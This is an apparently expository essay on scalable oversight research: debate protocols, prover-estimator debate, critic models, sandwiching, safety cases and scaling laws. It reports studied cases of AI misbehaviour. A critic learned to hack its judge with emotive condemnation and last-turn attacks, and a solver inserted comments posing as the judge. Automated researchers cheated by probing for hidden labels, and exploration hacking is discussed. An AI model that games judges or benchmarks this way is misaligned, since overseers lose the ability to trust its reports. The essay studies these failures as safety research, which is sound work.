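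Later experiments added little to this, which weakens the defence. Irving wrote in the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) that experiments on scalable oversight since then had been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments. Debates about a hidden story, for example, last a few rounds and usually turn on a few quotations, which leaves little room for an argument too large to search. Barnes recommended using well-trained judges who engage deeply with each question, and requiring the method to reach the right answer with very high reliability. Researchers who only want to beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin need many examples, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. Such an experiment is likely to produce a positive result even if this kind of failure is possible, because it is poorly suited to finding it.

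### A protocol built around the failure

The discovery led to new theory. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol in which the honest side can win without finding the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into a few sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that sub-claim until they reach something a person can judge directly. Alice gains points if she is right about the direction of Bob's error and loses points if she is wrong, in proportion to the error's size.

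In the example, Bob can say that exactly one of Alice's four claims is false and that each has a 75% chance of being true. That already implies that 8,633 isn't prime. Suppose Alice picks a range at random, says that 75% is too low, and the judge checks the range. Three times in four the claim is true and she gains 0.25. Otherwise it is false and she loses 0.75. On average she gets

0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0

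She could do better only if she knew something about where the divisor was. In longer debates she also scores by catching inconsistencies in Bob's estimates from one round to the next, and later rounds count for more. An honest Alice therefore comes out ahead even if Bob lies for most of the debate.

The guarantee holds only if Bob knows roughly what Alice knows, which is why Irving expects both to be copies of the same model or similar ones. If Alice were much stronger, she might know where the flaw is while Bob did not. An honest Alice must also be able to answer all the sub-claims she raises, and the final human verdict must be right. Even then, the protocol rewards honesty only on average over many questions.

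The most restrictive condition is stability, which means that small errors in the sub-claims have only a small effect on the conclusion. If each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

and a lower ρ means a more stable argument. If a conclusion needs all of ten sub-claims to be true, ρ is 10. If the claim is that most studies find a drug effective, and two thirds of them do, ρ is only 4.

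This number largely decides whether the protocol is practical. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ^d, where d is the number of rounds. Suppose Alice splits a claim into ten parts, three times over, which produces 1,000 final claims. With a ρ of 10, training needs on the order of 1,000 debates, so the protocol saves nothing compared with checking every claim. With a ρ of 4, it needs about 64. (Alice also has to keep the number of parts small. The limit that the proof places on Bob's workload grows as 2^(3q) for q sub-claims, which is already about a billion for ten.)

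If Alice is right but has only unstable arguments, she loses. The protocol would reject some truths to avoid accepting falsehoods. Rejecting a truth is the safer mistake, but it limits the protocol's usefulness. Brown-Cohen and Irving say they haven't settled whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but thought it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, because the protocol doesn't solve the examples from 2020.

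*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports the first attempt to train models with the whole protocol. It used questions about the QuALITY stories, with larger models standing in for the human judge. The trained models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative play. Guan and Hou say this happened because the mathematics describes the best strategies, which training may never find. They don't think small scale explains everything, but both players started as a model with one billion parameters, and before training the estimator sometimes failed to state a valid probability. The result is a useful warning to anyone planning a larger attempt, but it is weak evidence that one would fail.

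### Critics and marked errors

The most useful tools from this research are probably models that write critiques. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticise summaries, and people who read the critiques found flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that other people had planted to mislead them. Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, did the same for code in 2024. Their critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

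Such a critic is useful whether or not debate works as intended, and it may provide most of the benefit of debate. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026) tests how a protocol behaves under optimization pressure by applying best-of-N selection to the debaters' outputs, which uses less compute than training the debaters. On programming, logic puzzles and formal proofs, selecting the best proposals against a fixed critic worked about as well as improving both sides together. More rounds of debate helped when proposals had begun to exploit the judge.

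Training a critic to win can also teach it to mislead the judge. *RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* (2026) reports an experiment on competition mathematics in which one copy of a model proposed solutions, another criticised them and a smaller model judged. The solutions improved, and with the weaker of two judges they improved more than without a critic. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In the longer version, the critic would first agree that a solution looked correct and then attack it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

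The plots come from a single run of each version, and the researchers had spent more effort on the instructions for debate than on those for the baseline. They blame the debate's rules, which gave the critic the last word and no incentive to be honest. They suggest penalising spurious objections or having both sides make their final statements at once, but don't know whether these changes will keep working or whether subtler failures will follow. This is roughly what Cotra hoped for from prototypes, since a critic that had learned to pressure its judge would be a serious problem in a system that people relied on, and here it only led to some wrong verdicts on mathematics problems with known answers.

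The researchers had an answer key, so they could see that the judge was rejecting correct solutions. But a key doesn't show whether a judge who rejects a wrong solution has noticed what is wrong with it. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) points out that most experiments count only correct verdicts. Someone who rejects a flawed medical argument because it sounds hesitant gets the same score as someone who spots the wrong dosage, but judging by hesitancy will stop working once models sound confident.

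*FindTheFlaws* provides five datasets that let researchers tell these cases apart. They contain about 2,400 solutions and arguments that experts judged reliable enough to use, in medicine, science, mathematics, programming, law and Lojban. For most of the flawed ones, experts marked where the reasoning goes wrong or explained the mistake. In the law, surgery and Lojban questions, they assessed more than 4,000 sentences one by one. Some of the programming arguments reach the right verdict about a program for the wrong reason, so a judge who looks only at the verdict will miss the problem.

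The datasets also help explain why a protocol does worse on harder questions. The judge may be making more random mistakes, or the debaters may have learned to win with bad arguments. Only the second would train models to be dishonest, and we can't tell which is happening from accuracy alone.

Recchia and colleagues tested eight language models and found that their ability to detect the errors varied widely. Researchers can therefore use a model that does badly on a dataset as the judge and one that does well as the system to oversee. The newest models in the study date from the first half of 2025, so anyone planning such an experiment now would have to measure the gaps between models again.

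### Useful is not the same as safe

People who defend the experiments this way have to concede that usefulness isn't evidence of safety. A critic that finds more bugs is worth having even if nobody can ever oversee a superhuman programmer, so its success is little evidence about whether anyone will. A company could have excellent critics, well-chosen judges and thousands of marked errors, and still be unable to tell whether its most capable model was deceiving it.

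A more serious objection is that the experiments could make things worse, because developers who take a good score as assurance may deploy a system they would otherwise have held back, or drop a safeguard that was working. Developers are tempted to read scores this way. Irving noted in 2025 that many organisations plan to use scalable oversight for automated safety research, and that people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes. Researchers at Anthropic think the field is unlikely to understand alignment well enough in time, and even less likely to know whether it has succeeded.

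The history of obfuscated arguments supports both sides. When Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case for an AI researcher in 2025, they required a protocol that avoids such arguments. They might not have included this requirement without the human debates of 2020, so finding a failure early did change what people ask of a safety argument. But they also wrote that they believed a forthcoming protocol met the requirement, assuming stability. An early version of the prover-estimator paper then turned out to have an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three other researchers found the error, repaired the proof and became co-authors. The error did no harm because the safety case was only a sketch and stated its assumptions openly, but a company in a hurry might have been less careful.

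Cotra agreed that results which look good to people without being good are a major danger. The proposal partly addresses this danger by asking researchers to look for problems such as lying once a method seems to work. That would help, but most published experiments stop after comparing accuracy with a baseline. Researchers who justify their work by the failures it finds should at least say which failures their experiment could have found.

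Critics also say that companies would do much of this work anyway, because they want useful models. Cotra replied that a company trying to make money chooses easy tasks, hires the best supervisors it can get and uses whatever shortcuts suit the product, whereas sandwiching deliberately makes the job harder by excluding the best supervisors. Cotra also thought it mattered who did the work. Paul Christiano, who was worried about long-term risks, had led a 2020 project that used human feedback to train a model to summarise Reddit posts. Cotra guessed that a comparable paper might well have taken another year without him.

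A related worry was that impressive demonstrations would attract more investment in making AI powerful. Cotra estimated that each dollar spent on this research would have to attract about $100 of such investment to speed up AI by the same proportion as it sped up the research. Cotra thought that unlikely, but was somewhat less enthusiastic about the proposal because of the risk.

These answers date from before ChatGPT, and the one about commercial incentives now applies to some experiments better than others. Companies that sell AI programmers now have a strong reason to build critics that find bugs, so the case for doing that work to reduce long-term risk is weaker than it was. They have much less reason to pay people to debate for hours to learn whether a liar can hide a mistake. The defence is therefore strongest for slow experiments designed to make a method fail, and researchers have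 run few of those.

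## The reply that a tested mechanism should carry over

Building tools and finding failures early are good reasons to run sandwiching experiments, but they don't answer the critics' main point, that a success is weak evidence about superhuman AI. Another reply disputes that point. Its supporters agree that a score won't carry over, since judges who pick the right answer in 84% of debates about short stories might do much better or worse on anything else. But they argue that researchers who know why a protocol worked can ask whether the same reason will still hold when the model knows more than any expert. Aircraft engineers learn from scale models in wind tunnels in the same way. They know which features of the airflow have to match for the measurements to be a guide to the real aircraft, even though they don't expect the forces to be equal.

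### Why debate should work

For debate, the proposed reason is that refuting a false claim is easier than defending it. Irving and colleagues show how this could work in a debate about counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 50,847,535 primes below one billion, which is one too many. The judge cannot count them. Alice has to say how many are in each half of the range. Her two answers must add up to her total, so at least one of them is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half, and Bob again points to a wrong answer. After about 30 splits, Alice has made a false claim about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

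A range a million times as long would take only about 20 more splits. The judge's work barely grows as the question gets harder, and it doesn't depend on how clever Alice is. If disputes about medicine or computer code can be narrowed in the same way, a judge who can settle the last step today should still be able to settle it when the debaters are superhuman.

Irving and colleagues treat whether lying is harder in a given setting as an empirical question. The argument carries over only if several things stay true as models improve.

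Bob has to be able to find the false part. He can here because he is as good at counting primes as Alice is, but neither side can locate the flaw in an obfuscated argument.

The dispute also has to end in a step that a person can check. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters might narrow it down to whether one statement about "functors" follows from three others, and the judge could see that it does without knowing what a functor is. They expected this example to make readers uneasy, and wondered whether a debater could slip in a step that looks logical but hides a flaw. They also doubted that every question can be reduced to one step, because an expert who weighs many weak pieces of evidence may not be able to name one that decides the matter.

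The judge then has to check the step instead of taking a debater's word for it. Elasky and colleagues found that some AI judges stop checking once a critic joins in, and they propose an audit before anyone relies on debate. Developers would measure whether the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and whether the judge checks what the critic tells it. Knowing the mechanism helps here because it predicts where debate will fail. But only the second measurement would work on superhuman AI. Developers can see from transcripts whether a judge checks claims, however capable the debaters are, but nobody can measure how well the critic recognises wrong solutions without knowing the right ones.

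Finally, the truth has to remain easier to defend after training has made both sides more persuasive. The evidence is mixed. Experimenters usually treat the debater with the wrong answer as the liar, but *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) points out that lying also requires believing that the answer is wrong. In its experiments, models were more persuasive when they defended positions that matched their prior beliefs, which is mildly encouraging. However, their arguments against those beliefs got higher quality ratings in direct comparisons.

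In their work on mathematics problems, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested something closer to the mechanism. They used the correct answers to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the right verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. The model learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately when rewarded only for that, but it learned to convince the judge slowly, perhaps because the judge was stubborn or inconsistent. A critic may therefore recognise the right verdict and still fail to convince a judge of it.

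The theory doesn't easily explain their main success either. Their judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a solution with a mistake can still end in the right number. So even after the critic exposed a mistake, the judge might have had to solve the problem itself, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand why debate kept the judge reliable. In their transcripts, the solver trained without a critic learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge or as a critic, and it did this in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. The solver trained in debate did not end up with this habit. Debate may therefore have worked partly by discouraging a crude trick. If so, that part of its success would carry over only to systems whose tricks are as easy to expose.

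### Judges with known flaws

The mechanism is much easier to see in *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking*, a study that Julian Michael mentored. The study uses a simplified version of the party game Codenames. A language model sees six good words and four bad ones and gives a one-word clue. A program then guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue and stops when it guesses a bad one. The model's true score is the number of good words that the program guesses.

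The judge has to predict this score, and the researchers gave the judge specific flaws. A lazy judge overlooks two of the six good words. A neglectful judge overlooks two of the four bad words, so it rates some clues too highly. A biased judge considers every word but treats two of the bad ones as half as similar to the clue as they are.

Under one protocol, the model names its clue's target words, and the judge only decides whether the program will guess them all. (The researchers call this consultancy, although nobody assigns the model a wrong answer.) This protocol makes up for laziness, because the judge no longer has to search through the good words. Under another, a second model adds critiques, claiming in each that a particular bad word will come up before one of the targets. Critiques make up for neglect by drawing the judge's attention to words it would have overlooked, but they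 don't make up for bias, because a biased judge still misjudges the right word when it looks at it.

In some runs, the researchers also rewarded the model for misleading the judge, that is, for getting a higher score from the flawed judge than a flawless one would have given. With a neglectful judge and no protocol, adding this reward made the model much worse at the game, lowering its true score from 2.78 to 1.73, but its judged score fell only from 4.22 to 4.00.

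| Judge's flaw | Protocol | True score | True score when training rewarded misleading the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| Neglect | None | 2.78 | 1.73 |
| Neglect | Critiques | 2.95 | 2.87 |
| Bias | None | 2.69 | 1.46 |
| Bias | Critiques | 2.60 | 2.40 |

With critiques, a neglectful judge produced exactly the same results as a flawless one. Critiques also seem to protect somewhat against bias, since the true score fell only to 2.40, but this protection may not be real. The researchers repeated the experiment, replacing the language model with a search procedure that tried several clues and kept the one with the highest reward. When the judge was biased and the search was rewarded for misleading it, the true score fell to 1.16, with or without critiques. With a neglectful judge and critiques, the score stayed at 3.07. The language model may not have learned to exploit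 the bias fully, although the researchers think the search may also have benefited from noise in the program that compares words.

The judges in this study are short computer programs, and the researchers acknowledge that their code settled in advance which flaws each protocol would cover. The study is therefore no evidence about how neglectful or biased people are. It is more useful as an example of how to argue that a sandwiching result will generalise. The researchers believe that anyone who claims this should explain how the protocol makes up for the overseer's weaknesses and why it would also do so in the real task.

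The researchers illustrate this with a proposed law. An overseer has to read the text, predict the law's effects, and decide whether they serve its purpose. People might skim the text or predict badly, but AI assistants could take over both jobs, leaving the overseer to make the final judgement. Success at this task should therefore carry over only as far as people's final judgements are sound, and the researchers want more work on how those judgements are biased.

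A commenter pointed out that the game makes criticism unusually safe. The true score depends on whichever bad word is most similar to the clue, so the best critique names that word and can never be too persuasive. In a real debate, a critic can raise a convincing objection to a sound argument. One of the researchers replied that the biased judge covers this case. A biased judge could in principle, but the programmed bias only made the judge too lenient.

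Requiring a mechanism helps to sort the experiments on people. Gains that came from trusting the assistant don't meet the requirement. Debates about stories hidden from the judge have a better claim to meeting it, because a debater has reason to quote what the other side leaves out whether or not the text is a story.

### Moving to new tasks and larger models

If a method works for reasons that carry over, it should still work on a different task and with a larger model. Researchers can test both today. In the most ambitious attempt so far, described in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's flawed labels, the problem that Burns and colleagues studied.

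The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong one four billion. The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The AI researchers recovered 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

Anthropic then tried two of the new methods on tasks that the AI researchers hadn't used to develop them. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in checking mathematics and 0.47 in checking code, which was still double the human baseline. The other recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the model worse at checking code. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical report on the same study, Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain that the second method relied heavily on the guesses the strong model made before training, which were much less accurate for code.

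Anthropic applied one method to Claude Sonnet 4 in its production training system and found no significant improvement. The announcement calls this the AI researchers' most effective method, but according to the technical report it had scored 0.78, so the study includes no production test of the method that scored 0.97.

The method tried on Sonnet 4 uses the strong model's initial preferences to estimate where the weak model's labels are likely to be wrong and to correct them. On the production data, those preferences were too weak to correct much, and the half-point gain could easily be noise. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that they elicited the preferences too crudely, by asking only for a single letter, A or B.

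Both failures support the view that a mechanism is a better guide than a score. Nobody could have predicted from a score of 0.78 what would happen on Sonnet 4. Someone who knew that the method needed a strong model with clear initial preferences could have checked for them before training. With superhuman AI, however, a developer could see that the preferences were clear and still not know whether they were right.

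The 0.97 should also be discounted somewhat, because the AI researchers could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. This is Yudkowsky's problem of repeated tries on a large scale. In an extreme case, one AI researcher tried many random variations of a training run, kept whichever scored best and used that model to train the next. The AI researchers also worked out some of the hidden labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking how the score changed. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it found, but nobody on the team had predicted these tricks. Wen, Qiu and colleagues advise testing such methods on entirely new data.

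A follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had more success with larger models. The automated researchers had ten kinds of bad behaviour to correct, including deception and flattery. For every behaviour, the best-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the automated researchers had never seen. The selected methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. Methods developed with only one benchmark did not generalise. This fits Cotra's view that success in many domains is much better evidence than success in one.

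Anthropic also had Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65% of the distance to a perfect score on safety tests, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

The tests determined which corrections worked, so Sonnet 5 didn't have to judge that for itself, although the result looks like a weaker model successfully overseeing a stronger one. Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because benchmarks for them already exist, and contrast them with scalable oversight, which is hard to supervise. Their results are good evidence that training methods can carry over to larger models, but very little evidence that an overseer's judgement can.

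### Debate as the gap grows

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how the success of oversight depends on the capabilities of the overseer and the model being overseen. It used Elo ratings, which come from chess, and took each model's general rating from a website where people compare chatbots. A player rated 400 points above another should win about ten times as often as they lose.

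In the debate game, one model played both debaters and another was the judge. More capable judges did better, but more capable debaters made almost no difference. The pattern was similar for three of the four sets of questions. For the fourth, the judge's ability hardly mattered either.

Engels and colleagues call this promising because it suggests that an AI specialised in oversight could stay effective against extremely persuasive debaters. It is less encouraging for the theory behind debate. If refuting a lie is easier than telling one, making both debaters more capable should help the honest side and make judges more accurate, as happened in the experiment by Khan and colleagues. Here, the two sides' improvements seem to have cancelled out.

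Engels and colleagues then extended these trends to a system 400 points above its original overseer, allowing intermediate models to oversee one another. They estimated that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% for a judge who tossed a coin. The estimated success rates generally fell as the gap widened, and the rate for debate approached 50%.

The estimate is rough, because each set had only 20 questions and the models' ratings spanned 274 points, so the researchers never observed a gap of 400. The models are also old, and the researchers prompted them to debate but didn't train them for it. Still, anyone who argues that debate will carry over needs a curve of this kind. Even if refuting lies remains somewhat easier than telling them, judges' accuracy could sink towards chance, because a small advantage for the truth is of little use to a judge who can't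 follow the argument.

### Experiments inside a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular way. It forces developers to write down every assumption that a mechanism depends on. Buhl and colleagues build theirs, for an AI researcher trained by debate, on four claims:

1. Training has taught the model to play the debate game nearly as well as possible.
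2. A model that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small while the model is in use.
4. The model can't cause unacceptable harm with so few wrong answers.

Trial debates with human judges provide evidence for part of the second claim. Since nobody can check all of the model's answers directly, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure that follows up every possible argument and asks a judge about each one. They need to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this procedure and that those answers are mostly true. The answers can be true only if people judge the final steps of an argument well, which trial debates would test.

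An experiment with this purpose has to measure judges' systematic errors rather than their average accuracy. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to cancel out over a long training run, so they worry only about systematic ones, such as a bias that debaters can learn to exploit. They don't know how low the systematic error has to be. Their safety case identifies where the argument depends on good judgement carrying over from mathematics, where researchers can check it, to questions without known answers, but they accept that it may not carry over.

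Sandwiching experiments can't test much of the rest. The first claim fails if a model engages in exploration hacking, meaning that it avoids its best arguments during training so that training won't reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues have ideas for detecting this but no reliable method, which they call a major gap. The second claim also requires debaters to be able to break true conclusions into steps, which may be impossible when a researcher's sense of which experiment to run comes from long experience. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the overall argument is "not strong with current techniques".

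An invented example shows how much a good experiment could add. Suppose everything else in the safety case has a 30% chance of holding, and excellent trial debates raise the chance that people judge well enough from 60% to 90%. If the two are independent, the chance that the whole argument holds rises from 18% to 27%:

0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18

0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27

Other researchers question whether these documents should be called safety cases. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), safety cases in established industries help engineers find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas alignment safety cases tend to justify a system that developers have already built.

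Buhl and colleagues also use their safety case to decide which experiments to run next. Most debate experiments so far have used the QuALITY stories and simple protocols that hardly break a question into parts. Buhl and colleagues want to know whether training reliably reaches the best play, whether obfuscated arguments turn up in practice, and which mistakes people make systematically. The answer to any of these questions could be discouraging even if the judges in an experiment beat their baseline.
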